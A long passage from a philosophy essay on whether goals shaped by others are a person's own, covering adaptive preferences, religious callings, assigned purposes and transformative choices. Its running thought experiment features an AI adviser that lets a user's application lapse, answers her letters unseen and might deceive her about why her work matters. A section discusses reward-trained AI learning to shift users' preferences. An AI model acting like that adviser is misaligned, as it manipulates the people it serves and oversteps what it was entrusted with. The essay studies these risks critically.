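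### Answers that the adviser wrote

At lunch, Ines's sister asks why she is spending her life in a swamp. Ines replies with figures the adviser gave her on peak flow, the cost of flood walls and the number of houses at risk.

Westlund can allow this, since everyone learns most of their reasons from other people. It matters, though, how Ines responds to a question she has no answer ready for. If her sister asks about the silt and Ines says that she'll check with the adviser, she is deferring to expertise. If her sister asks whether she minds seeing her nephews only at Christmas, and she says the same thing, she seems to take the question as meant for someone else. Garnett calls it hidden deference when a person acts on another's wishes but cites reasons that don't move her, and he notes that the other person may have supplied those reasons. Hidden deference can be hard to detect, even in oneself,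 but over time we may notice that she always finds reasons for whatever the other person wants.

An adviser could also damage Ines's readiness to answer by supplying answers that are too good. Rocha mentions Clayton Bigsby, a comedy character who is a blind white supremacist, doesn't know he is black, and has written many books defending his views. Rocha thinks Westlund has to count Bigsby as autonomous, because he can defend his views against anyone. Westlund replies that Bigsby is too confident in his arguments to consider that he might be wrong, and that being answerable takes some humility. If the adviser prepares Ines for every objection she could meet, she may stop listening to objections.

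The adviser could instead help Ines question the marsh. Christman argues in his commentary on Westlund that if the purpose of answering to critics is to make sure we hold our commitments for good reasons, a machine "cleverly programmed to ask the right questions" would be enough. Westlund thinks answerability also means recognising a demand that others can legitimately make on us. But she lets some of the critics be imaginary, and a machine should be able to do at least what an imagined critic does. The difficulty in Ines's case is that the machine asking the questions also proposed the marsh. The farmer whose field is going to flood would be a better examiner, because he has every reason to ask about what the adviser would leave out.

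Suppose he writes to her, and the adviser, which handles her letters, sends him courteous, accurate replies that she never sees. Westlund thinks someone can be answerable without ever being challenged, so she would still count Ines as answerable if Ines would have taken his complaint seriously. Stoljar doubts that people become ready to take complaints seriously where nobody challenges them, and it seems just as doubtful that Ines would stay ready for long if the adviser dealt with every complaint before it reached her.

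## Preferences that adapt to the options someone else leaves open

In marsh variant (b), the adviser influences Ines only through her mail. It lets her application for the teaching course lapse, and someone else gets the flat in her sister's city. It doesn't argue with her or implant any preference. If she later comes to prefer the marsh to everything she lost, the change happens in her own mind, and she may not notice it. A preference is adaptive when someone forms it in response to the options she has. Philosophers disagree about when this is a defect.

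### The fox and the grapes

The standard example is an old fable that Jon Elster used in *Sour Grapes* (1982). A fox wants some grapes, finds that he can't reach them and decides that they are sour. Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so the fact that he doesn't want them now is a poor excuse for keeping them from him.

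Elster says that this kind of change happens "behind my back". Wanting what one can't get is painful, and the pain changes what one wants without any decision. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone notices his frustration, understands its cause, and deliberately trains himself to want what he can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A man in a mediocre marriage who plans his character tends to cultivate his wife's good points, whereas one who adapts tends to dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting even less than they could get.

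A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or may only have adapted to it. Elster suggests imagining that he moves back. If his old preference returns just because he is on the farm again, he had only adapted. The test is rough, since a preference that survives the move back could also be an addiction.

A preference isn't defective merely because it arose unconsciously, since hunger does too. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, therefore attributes the defect in adaptive preferences to covert influence. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's preference once she knew about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares him to cinema-goers who want ice cream because the film contained single-frame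 advertisements for it. In both cases, the person's own account of her preference is unrelated to the real explanation, so she isn't deciding for herself what is worth wanting.

Many apparent cases of adaptation involve no change in preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent for music, she chooses philosophy, which is still her second choice. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to being a great composer. Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about that change, because she has found no new merit in philosophy and her reason for preferring it is that doing so will make her happier. It is like believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay her to believe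 it. He also thinks that adapting is often wise, and that this sort of irrationality doesn't make a preference any less her own.

### A wife, an athlete and a surgeon

Three people show how the main accounts differ. The first, whom Enoch discusses, lives in a society where women commonly go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She is malnourished and prefers it that way. The second is a runner who loses the use of her legs, takes up wheelchair basketball and says she wouldn't go back to running even if she could. The third is a surgeon whose hospital makes everyone retire at 65. After one miserable winter, he comes to prefer tending his vegetable garden to operating.

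Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader ask whether the preference is bad for the person. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband because she thought that abuse, though painful and bad, was part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum thinks everyone should be able to have basic goods such as health and physical safety, whatever they have learned to settle for. Khader worries about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect to disappear in better ones. Both would want to improve the wife's situation, and neither would be concerned about the athlete or the gardening surgeon, though they would worry if the surgeon had settled for drinking and watching daytime television.

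This seems the right way to decide who needs help, but it doesn't tell us whether a preference is the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Khader's view, adaptive preferences are compatible with autonomy. Enoch also argues that content alone never stops a preference from being someone's own. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reasons similarly that when preferences are genuine and their content is untroubling, only their history can weaken a person's consent.

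Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it. The wife wants what she wants because her society wrongs her. If she endorses her hunger wholeheartedly, this may only show how deeply the oppression has affected her. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part in the history, the less autonomous the preference. The injustice must also shape the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and the victim still loves playing after his release. Enoch thinks this love is the victim's own, because the injustice is incidental to it. He admits that he can't say exactly what the right way is.

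The athlete passes Enoch's test if her injury was an accident, and probably also if a drunk driver caused it, since the crime has as little to do with basketball as the kidnapping has to do with the piano. The surgeon is a harder case. If compulsory retirement is unjust, Enoch seems committed to saying that the surgeon's preference for gardening is less than fully his own, but it is odd for that to depend on employment law.

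Pettigrew (2024) raises this kind of objection in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* He imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prefers to solve his problems alone. The man can't fight the police and the street attacks by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over the years he comes to value working together more than he ever valued doing things alone. Oppression produced that preference directly, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous. Enoch can reply that someone can later make such a preference her own by endorsing it, perhaps with full knowledge of how it arose. But then whether the preference is her own depends on how she responds to it as well as on where it came from.

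Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational. He thinks the good ones are those the person endorses on reflection. This is sensible for the athlete and the surgeon, who would otherwise waste years mourning what they can't have. It is much less convincing for the wife, who may endorse her hunger however long she thinks about it. Oshana would say that whatever the wife prefers, she lacks the power to live otherwise. Bruckner's view probably fits most adaptation in ordinary life, where people adjust to age, bad luck and modest talent, and nobody has taught them to think little of themselves.

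### Setting the menu

Someone can be the source of another person's goal without acting directly on her desires, by deciding which options she has. Elster distinguishes this from deliberate manipulation. On his account, subjects become content with little because it spares them frustration, even though their contentment also benefits their rulers. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers could produce this contentment on purpose. An adviser that knows Ines intimately may be better able to produce it than a Roman emperor, since it could predict that she would stop missing an option, remove it, and wait. But its prediction might be wrong. Elster mentions people who prefer London when they live in Paris and Paris when they live in London, and if Ines were like them, she would want the course more once it was gone.

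In Enoch's version of the sour grapes fable, the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs the story. If the fox then stops wanting them, Enoch says, the change is nonautonomous, although it wouldn't have been if the vine had simply been too high.

On this view, it matters who lost Ines's application. If the adviser let it lapse, her later love of the marsh is less her own than if the college had mislaid the form, even if her thoughts are the same either way. But the botched designs in the debate about Ernie suggested that a planner's intention can't make this sort of difference. It seems better to say that the marsh is equally her own goal in both cases, but that when the adviser let the application lapse, another agent decided which lives she could choose from. That is a serious loss of self-government, and she has a complaint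 against the adviser that she wouldn't have against a muddled college office. The wife's case is different because her society taught her to expect little, and so shaped her values as well as her options.

People sometimes restrict their own options. Elster notes that some people marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. Ines also restricts her own options if she knows that she dithers and asks the adviser to withdraw her application. Elster warns that even a restriction people choose may end up sustaining the preference that led them to choose it.

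Enoch's account also needs an independent way to tell whether a set of options is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. The women grow moderately altruistic, the men moderately selfish, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, whether they are depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew fears that there may be no fact of the matter. Enoch can say that we often recognise an injustice without a complete theory, and in (b) we do, because the adviser neglected a form that Ines trusted it to handle. If the adviser had only failed to mention teaching, it would be harder to say whether it wronged her, since nobody has a right to hear about every life they might lead.

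### Ines's ratings, a year apart

To put numbers on (b), suppose that only the course disappears and the move to her sister's city stays open. At first, Ines rates teaching 9 out of ten, the marsh 6 and the move 4. The application lapses and she takes up the marsh. Her preferences haven't adapted yet, because she is just taking her second choice. A year later she rates the marsh 8, teaching 3 and the move still 4.

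By her old ratings she has lost 3 points, because she has a 6 instead of a 9, but by her new ratings she has gained 5, because she has an 8 instead of a 3. A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't reach a verdict, since each set of ratings favours a different life. One who adds up satisfaction can compare teaching by her old tastes, at 9, with the marsh by her new ones, at 8, and conclude that she is 1 point worse off. This assumes that she would have enjoyed teaching as much as she expected and that a point means the same in both years. Awkwardly, the sum would favour what the adviser did if she had come to rate the marsh 10.

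Elster tentatively offers a test that doesn't depend on adding points. When the available options change, a preference may become a tie or a tie may become a preference, but a preference shouldn't reverse. Ines fails this test. Her rating of the marsh rose from 6 to 8, which could easily be the result of a year spent there, but that change alone would have left teaching ahead at 9. The order reversed because her rating of teaching fell, though she learned nothing about teaching that year. If she had instead raised the marsh to 9 and left teaching where it was, she would have passed the test, and Elster would call the tie a sign of Stoic self-mastery.

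| Standard | Verdict on Ines after a year |
|---|---|
| Her old ratings | She lost 3 points |
| Her new ratings | She gained 5 points |
| Each life by the tastes that go with it | She lost 1 point |
| No reversed rankings | Her preference for the marsh over teaching fails |
| No covert influence | It fails if she rates teaching 3 only because she can't have it |
| Basic flourishing | No objection, since marsh work leaves her healthy and secure |
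| No injustice in its history | It is less than fully hers, though she could make it so |
| Her own appraisal on reflection | It is sensible if she stands by it |

Elster's test isn't conclusive, because a person who learns something important can also reverse her rankings for good reasons. It would help to tell Ines about the lapsed form and get her a place on the course. If her rating of teaching goes straight back to 9, she had only adapted. If she thinks it over and still prefers the marsh, the preference counts as her own on nearly every account in the table.

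Reopening the option could make her unhappier. Suppose the news puts teaching back at 9 and the marsh back at 6, but the course turns out to be full. She now enjoys her days less than before anyone told her. Elster thinks such a loss can be worth accepting, because the smallest loss of satisfaction can't always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. His example is the Industrial Revolution, which may have made people want more than it gave them. Even if it did, he says, we shouldn't conclude that it was a mistake, just as we wouldn't solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

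### Machines that gain by changing what people want

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Zinke thinks the second way sometimes seems morally right, but it creates a problem for anyone who trains an AI system by rewarding it for satisfying people. Suppose the marsh is the only project the adviser can arrange, and its reward is Ines's rating of her project a year later. The adviser earns 6 if her ratings stay as they are and 8 if they change. It gets 2 extra points for whatever makes her rate the marsh more highly, even if the marsh is no better than before. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it.

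Micah Carroll and colleagues formalised this problem in 2024, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes. The usual model of a system that learns from reward is a Markov decision process, in which the system's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. In Carroll's version, the person's reward function is part of the state, so the system's actions can change how they are scored. In this model, a system that learns from demonstrations favours the person's early preferences, and one that learns from feedback people give after interacting with it favours their later ones. For Ines, the first system would count the lapsed application as a loss of 3 and the second as a gain of 5.

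Carroll's group also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may follow a plan only if every reward function rates it at least as good as doing nothing. If doing nothing means Ines posts her own form, letting the form lapse breaks the rule, because her old ratings put the marsh below teaching. But the rule would also forbid the honest conversation in (a) if it changed her ratings by the same amount. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so a system that follows the rule will often do nothing.

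The model also assumes that inaction leaves a person's preferences unchanged, which is false when the inaction is by whoever controls the person's options. The adviser already handles Ines's mail, so she loses the course when it does nothing.

Kanwal and Tran consider it impossible to stop AI systems from influencing people's preferences. They propose instead that a system should aim at people's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't worsen conflicts between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values. She should approve of how things went when she looks back. Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate. And the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

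The adviser in (b) could satisfy several of these. Ines isn't in conflict, and she approves when she looks back, since the second limit uses her preferences at the end. The adviser violates the limit on accuracy only if Ines has started telling herself something false, such as that the course was badly taught. Keeping options open is the most promising safeguard, but it weakens as the adviser becomes more confident, and an adviser that predicts her well will often be confident.

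Whether influence stays within the limit depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that Ines posts the form and keeps her old ratings, her preferences have moved 8 points in a year, 2 on the marsh and 6 on teaching. Spread evenly, that is two-thirds of a point a month, within a speed limit of one point a month. The proposal also caps a running total of the monthly gaps, which would reach 52 by December if the form lapsed at New Year. Whether 52 is too much depends on a budget that Kanwal and Tran don't specify. If the baseline is instead an adviser that does nothing with her mail, the measured influence is zero. The measure also doesn't distinguish changes caused by good arguments from changes caused by a missing envelope.

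Neither proposal settles which of a person's changing preferences should count. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes are improvements, and that limiting a system's influence against a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where existing preferences reflect harms like discrimination. An adviser under such a limit would reach it by persuading the malnourished wife to eat, but would stay well within it by helping her go hungry more efficiently. To allow the persuasion and forbid the help, its designers would need a view about what is good for her or what she is owed, and the accounts that supply such a view disagree about Ines.

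## Callings and purposes assigned by a higher being

A Proposer who knew exactly what was good for Ines would not have to choose between these accounts. Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that God knows this about everyone, and many think that God gives particular people particular tasks. Suppose Ines is a churchgoer and tells her sister that God wants her to restore the marsh. If she is right, her goal comes from a being that made her, knows her completely and has unlimited power over her. All this would be alarming in an AI adviser, but believers often regard a calling as the most personal goal they have.

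### From the monastery to the workshop

The word "vocation" comes from the Latin *vocatio*, a call, summons or invitation, as Baylor University (2022) explains. Medieval Christians mostly used it for the life of monks, nuns and priests. Martin Luther thought this was a mistake, because he believed that a shoemaker or a mother who works faithfully serves God as well as any monk. He used the German word *Beruf*, "calling", for ordinary occupations too, and it is now the usual German word for an occupation.

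According to Thompson (2018), the sociologist Max Weber claimed that the Protestant reformers introduced the idea of work as a calling. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber argued that the Puritans treated steady, disciplined work as a religious duty, and that the discipline outlasted the religion. *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"* (Labaree, 2019) quotes his conclusion: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." If Weber is right, many people still live by a demand once attributed to a God they no longer believe in.

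Luther's teaching can also suggest that God wants everyone to stay in the job society gave them. First Things' *Vocation* describes how the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer rejected this "pseudo-Lutheran" view. He thought a call from Jesus includes earthly duties but always goes beyond them, and can involve sharp protest against the world. If a calling did not go beyond those duties, it would add nothing to what parents, employers and neighbours already expect.

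### A task with one's name on it

There are far more good causes than anyone can serve. In *Vocation*, Robert Adams (1987) worries that someone who takes them all seriously will scatter her efforts, feel crushed or do nothing. He asks what makes a particular task hers to do. General moral principles sometimes settle this, as when she has made a promise. But no such principle requires Ines to restore a marsh when she could teach.

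Adams defines a vocation as a command from God to one person that doesn't follow from general principles together with the ordinary facts of her situation. He adds that a vocation can also be an invitation, which offers her a possibility without strictly obliging her. In his later book, which he summarises in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (Adams, 2002), he speaks of goods that God gives us to love, by invitation or command. People can seriously love only a few of the things worth loving, so it helps them to see some of those things as particularly theirs. *A Summoned Life* (2025) finds a similar idea outside Christianity, in the *Analects* of Confucius, where Heaven calls people to love particular goods in their actual circumstances.

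Adams considers the objection that it is alienating to let someone else's command, rather than one's own preferences, shape one's life. He agrees that this would be true of a vocation that had little to do with the person's desires and feelings. But he thinks a believer usually discovers God's purpose through her desires and feelings, and should doubt a vocation that none of her deeply rooted aspirations support. He contrasts God with a supervisor who doesn't much care which employee gets which task.

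Adams illustrates this with a North American Christian who believes that God is calling her to be a medical missionary in Bolivia. When people ask why, she says "God has laid this concern on my heart." Adams thinks she means that her concern is how she perceives what God wants, and that God wanted it before she felt anything, not that she ought to go because she feels strongly about it. He also denies that people can simply give themselves a vocation. If he trained himself to be gregarious, he says, his success wouldn't make gregariousness part of what he ought to be.

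So the missionary learns from her desire that the task suits her, but God's purpose also shaped that desire. In the marsh variants (d) and (e), the Proposer likewise gives Ines the desire that makes the goal seem right for her. Believers can answer that God has no bad purposes and shaped the missionary from the beginning, so there was no earlier self to overwrite. Nobody can say this of the adviser in (d). If Ines felt a deep concern for the marsh after the implant, she could learn from it only what the adviser wanted her to feel.

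Adams lists tests for a supposed calling, because he doesn't think a strong feeling is enough. The calling should agree with what the person and her community believe about ethics and God's purposes, and fit the other known facts about her and the world. It should last through prayer and hardship, and have good results when she acts on it. If someone felt called to paint but all his pictures were worse than mediocre, we might suspect he was mistaken, though no amount of failure would have made Adams doubt Archbishop Desmond Tutu's calling to speak out against apartheid. A thorough adviser could make sure Ines passed most of these tests by choosing a project she was good at. It would have the least control over her community's judgment, unless it advised the community too.

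Whether God's call leaves room for an answer depends partly on whether it is an invitation or a command. *What's Love Got to Do with It?* argues that the idea of an authoritative call of divine love is incoherent, because a call that demands submission rests on superior power and the threat of punishment, whereas a call that expresses love invites people to share that love. Adams's account of obligation suggests a reply. He thinks obligations come from what other people actually demand of us in relationships we have reason to value. If a friend in hospital insists that we visit, her demand binds us because of the friendship, though she has no power over us.

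*A Study of a Christian Conception of Vocation in Networked Life* (Csorba, 2023) compares Adams with the theologian Oliver O'Donovan. They differ in part over how much people decide for themselves which of the goods God offers are theirs to pursue. Csorba advises restraint in deciding this, because the goods should remain an offering and people are tempted to take them over. But a goal is more clearly someone's own if she helped choose it. Ines might hear only a call to care for the land around her town, and choose the marsh herself.

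### Abraham and Isaac

Adams thinks a sense of calling can justify more than a strong desire can. A missionary who feels called to Bolivia can be justified in going even if this distresses her family. She would have a much weaker excuse if she left them just because she badly wanted to visit tin mines there.

In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham ties the boy up on a mountain and raises the knife, but an angel stops him. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), Søren Kierkegaard describes this as a "teleological suspension of the ethical", in which a command to one individual overrides duties that apply to everyone. He thinks Abraham can't explain himself to his family, since they could understand only reasons that would hold for anyone.

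Adams calls Abraham a poor model for Christians. He argues that a person in the Christian tradition, with the usual range of religious experience, could never be justified in believing that God wanted him to kill his son. In the *Precis* he adds that our ethical sensibility has to help control our judgments about God. This lets conscience overrule apparent commands, though some believers will think God's commands should overrule conscience. But without this check, anyone who could convincingly imitate God's voice could get a believer to do anything.

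Even if the command really came from God, killing Isaac isn't a goal Abraham could recognise as his vocation by Adams's standard, because he loves Isaac and nothing in his character inclines him to kill his son. His commitment to obeying God, whatever God asks, is his own. He had already left his country when God told him to, and would presumably have sacrificed a ram just as readily. He resembles Garnett's soldier, who autonomously chose a life in which others give the orders. Abraham can be wholeheartedly devoted to God even if not everything he does out of devotion is a goal of his own.

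Adams finds a more plausible example in Kierkegaard's life. Kierkegaard became engaged to Regine Olsen, saw the next day that he had made a mistake, and later broke off the engagement against her wishes. He wrote of "a divine protest". In *Stages on Life's Way*, one character wonders whether a soldier on a spiritual frontier, who never knows when the fighting will start again, should take a wife. Another says of the same man that marriage might have made him happy, but that a happy husband is not what he ought to be. Adams reads these passages as largely autobiographical. He doubts that God calls anyone to be melancholy, and thinks Kierkegaard's treatment of Olsen was indefensible, but he finds it credible that Kierkegaard was called to a kind of inward struggle that would have spoiled a marriage. Unlike the command to Abraham, this calling agreed with much that Kierkegaard already was.

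### Gadgets and paper-knives

Sartre (1946) compared the traditional view of creation to the making of a paper-knife. Nobody makes a paper-knife without knowing what it is for, so its essence, the plan of what it is, comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator usually imagine God as a supremely skilled craftsman who makes human beings in the same way. Sartre, an atheist, held that human beings exist before they have any essence and define themselves by what they do.

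Sartre compared a person created by God to a paper knife, which is made for a purpose. The comparison fails even if God exists, because a knife can't refuse to cut. Parents sometimes have a second child so that the first will have a playmate, and the child may turn out to prefer reading. Their plan explains why she exists, but she still has to decide what to do, like everyone else. Sartre's contrast between people with a maker and people without one applies only if the maker also controls how the person chooses, as the goddess Diana does with Ernie in Alfred Mele's thought experiment.

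In a 1957 lecture on the meaning of life, Kurt Baier objected that it would be disrespectful for God to assign people a purpose. He imagined asking a man in livery at a garden party, "What is your purpose?" He said the question would be insulting because it treats the man as "a gadget, a domestic animal, or perhaps a slave". We can say without insult that a sheepdog has a purpose, but saying it of a person implies that someone else sets his goals and that his own wishes count for little. Even if God's purpose were good for the man, the arrangement would still be degrading, and it would also be paternalistic.

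Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, asks when an assigned purpose would be disrespectful. Metz applies Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means, identifies four ways God might violate it, and responds to each.

1. Coercion. God might threaten people with hell if they refuse. Metz thinks that threats needn't be disrespectful if they are a side effect of punishing people as they deserve. But nobody can deserve infinite punishment for finite wrongs, so he suspects that defenders of assigned purposes must give up eternal hell.
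2. Exploitation. God might offer heaven in return for obedience, as someone might offer a starving woman food. Metz thinks this depends on what the offer is for. It would be exploitative to ask the woman for sex or a kidney, but much less clearly so to ask her to work part-time in a soup kitchen.
3. Condescension. Even without threats or rewards, it sounds patronising to tell someone "this is the reason that you exist". Metz replies that God could make a request. A father might tell his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be another good person in the world, and that he hopes she will share this aim.
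4. Creation for a bad reason. A couple who have a child because they want a musician in the family may wrong the child even if they never push her towards music. Metz replies that creating someone partly so that she will act morally needn't mean treating her merely as a means.

These replies work best when the purpose is to be a good person, which everyone already ought to be. It is harder to defend God if the purpose is restoring a particular marsh, because that looks more like wanting someone to be a musician. Sagid Salles raised a related objection in 2010. If God gives everyone the same purpose, people with worse luck have less chance of fulfilling it, which is unfair. If God fits a purpose to each person, then someone whose purpose is to be a human rights lawyer can't find as much meaning in playing the piano, which restricts her choice.

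In *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, Metz (2013) suggests three ways God could do so. God could give everyone the same purpose and measure each person's life by how much progress she made relative to what she could have made. Someone who made 90 per cent of the progress she could would have a meaningful life, even if she fell far short of the goal itself, and someone who made 35 per cent would not. Alternatively, God could give each person several purposes to choose from, so that a lawyer might equally have become a philosopher or a labour organiser. Metz is less sure of his third suggestion, that a single purpose might be part of who someone is. She could then no more complain about having it than about being born in one century rather than another.

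The suggestion about identity would justify too much, because the makers of Petersen's laundry-loving servant could say the same to any servant who complained that it had never had a choice. Metz allows that someone could still object to what a purpose contains, but Baier would object to any single assigned purpose. The version with several purposes is much better because it is close to Adams's idea of an invitation and leaves the person something to decide.

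But Baier's objection is mainly about the giver. If God had created Ines to restore the marsh, she would have a complaint against God, though her love of the marsh could still be her own, as in (e).

### Food for someone else

Thomas Nagel doubted that a role in a higher plan would give anyone's life meaning. In "The Absurd" (1971), he imagined that other creatures were raising us for food. Our lives would then matter to them, but it isn't clear how that would make them matter to us. We also wouldn't know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance. Nagel granted that serving God is usually supposed to be different, because believers hope to share in God's glory. He still thought that we could step back and question a divine plan just as we can question our own plans.

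In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick thought a cosmic role would satisfy us only if it drew on things about ourselves that we value. Being food for important intergalactic travellers would not satisfy us, he said, even if they praised our taste afterwards.

These examples show the difference between a person's own purpose and a purpose others have for her. A chicken raised for stew doesn't share that purpose. Ines wants to restore the marsh because of the floods and the herons. If she learned that the adviser had proposed the restoration to secure cooling water for its computers, that wouldn't make her work more meaningful, and she might well feel used. But she would still have her original reasons for doing it. A calling adds meaning only if the person called can come to share the caller's reasons, as a missionary can share God's concern for the sick.

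### What people with callings report

Psychologists who study work have mostly asked whether a calling makes people happier. Duffy, Dik and colleagues (2018) count more than 200 studies in ten years. These link a sense of calling with greater meaning and satisfaction in work and life, especially among people who can live out their calling.

Fewer studies have asked whether the supposed source of a calling matters. In *Does the Source of a Calling Matter?* (Duffy, Allan and colleagues, 2014), 200 employed adults chose the description that best fitted the origin of their calling. The options were an external summons (from God, family tradition or the needs of society), destiny (being meant for the work) and perfect fit (work that suited their abilities and interests). The three groups did not differ significantly in how far they were living out their calling, in job satisfaction or in life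 satisfaction. But living out a calling was more closely linked to life satisfaction among those who chose destiny than in the other two groups.

This is some evidence that people don't find a goal less satisfying because they think it came from outside themselves, but weak evidence that the source makes no difference at all. Even with equal groups of about 67 people, a comparison between two of them would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time. The external summons category also combines a call from God with a call to join a grandfather's law firm. Participants reported where they thought their callings came from, so someone whose father steered him into medicine from the age of six may sincerely say that it was a perfect fit.

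The result about destiny seems the most useful for someone like Ines. If she thinks the marsh was her destiny, she may be happier than others while the work goes well and suffer more if the marsh is lost to the sea. The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show this, but if it is true, an adviser would have a reason not to tell her that she was born to restore wetlands.

### Purposes for people nobody needs

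Someone who believes in God can hope for a calling no matter how little other people need her. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what purposes would remain for the rest of us in a "post-instrumental" condition, where technology is so advanced that no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, as they already do in Ines's case, but people still have hobbies and projects. In deep redundancy, almost any project would go better without people. Nanobots could exercise our muscles while we slept, and machines could restore the marsh before Ines started work.

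One of Bostrom's answers is artificial purpose, which he compares to golf in a podcast interview, Greenberg's *The path to utopia* (2024). Golfers adopt an arbitrary goal that includes a limit on the means, since a player who carried the ball to each hole by hand wouldn't be playing golf. Similarly, people could decide to restore a marsh using only spades. Hammerton also uses the term for tasks that an AI system designs for people, which makes the system a Proposer.

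Bostrom also considers purposes that one person gives another. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* quotes his phrase "gift of purpose" for what we receive when a friend needs us, personally, to do something. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes an extreme version. Person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, and alters their own brain if necessary to keep the pledge. B then has to climb Everest to rescue A from sadness, and A has done some good by giving B a purpose. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, since no machine can do that for them.

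Sartre's objection doesn't apply to any of these gifts, because the recipient already exists and nobody designed her for the task. If it applies to anyone, it would apply to people whose makers created them to enjoy some task.

Metz's four cases show where Baier's objection applies. If B never asked for a purpose, A's pledge looks like emotional blackmail. "I'll be miserable unless you do it" is a threat, and it resembles the silence of the mother who didn't want her daughter to teach. If A and B arranged it together, B has chosen the purpose, which is more like signing up for a race. Either way, B needs to be able to decline without ruining A's life. God could presumably bear a refusal, but a friend who has altered her own brain may not.

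Nagel's worry is more serious for the pledge than for the grandmother's wish. B's climb matters to A only because A arranged for it to matter, so it is hard to see what B could share in A's purpose. The grandmother wanted to be remembered by her family for its own sake, and she would have wanted this even if everyone had had plenty to do. Adams's account of obligation fits her wish well, because it comes from a relationship that her descendants have reason to value and is directed at them in particular.

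An AI system that designs tasks for people is in a weaker position than either A or the grandmother, since it may not need anything from those people. It can offer Ines an enjoyable challenge, which she can adopt as she might take up golf. But it can't truthfully tell her that it needs her unless it does. It might still help her find people who need her.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in such a world would lack something that Metz's own theory of meaning requires, because people could no longer produce value. He asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around them. Adams's later idea of vocation offers some support for this view, because he describes a calling as a good given to someone to love. He also thinks people can stand for a good they are powerless to promote. Ines could love the marsh, know its birds and show it to children, even if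 machines had done all the digging.

The adviser might think she needs more than that. It might be able to restore the marsh in an afternoon but leave the work to her so that she has something to do. If it tells her this, she can decide whether to keep digging, and her goal is no more suspect than a golfer's. If it lets her believe that the town will flood without her, it is deceiving her, and she has adopted the goal for a false reason. She might have preferred not to know, but the adviser can't find that out by asking her.

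## Life-changing choices proposed by someone who knows how they turn out

Some goals would change Ines so much that the woman who answered afterwards would be very different from the one who answered beforehand. Suppose restoring the marsh means living there for years as its warden, nearly alone, with a hut and a boat. The adviser correctly predicts that this life would change what she cares about and that she would come to love it.

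In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) doubts that the usual theory of rational choice covers such cases. She compares the theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. People can weigh up the options when they buy a car, but they can't usefully do so with identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021), so they just pick one. Big decisions fall outside the theory because they change the standards by which the person will judge the result. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether we use his standards from before he had the child or after.

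### Vampires and parents

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the problem its best-known form. In the talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who is immortal, fast and strong and drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they say it is wonderful. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) adds a reason to doubt them. Vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and the bite may have twisted what your friends and relatives want.

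An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have an experience that is transformative in both ways.

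Paul's main real example is having a first child. The argument in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) goes roughly like this.

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to assign at least a rough value to the outcomes of each option.
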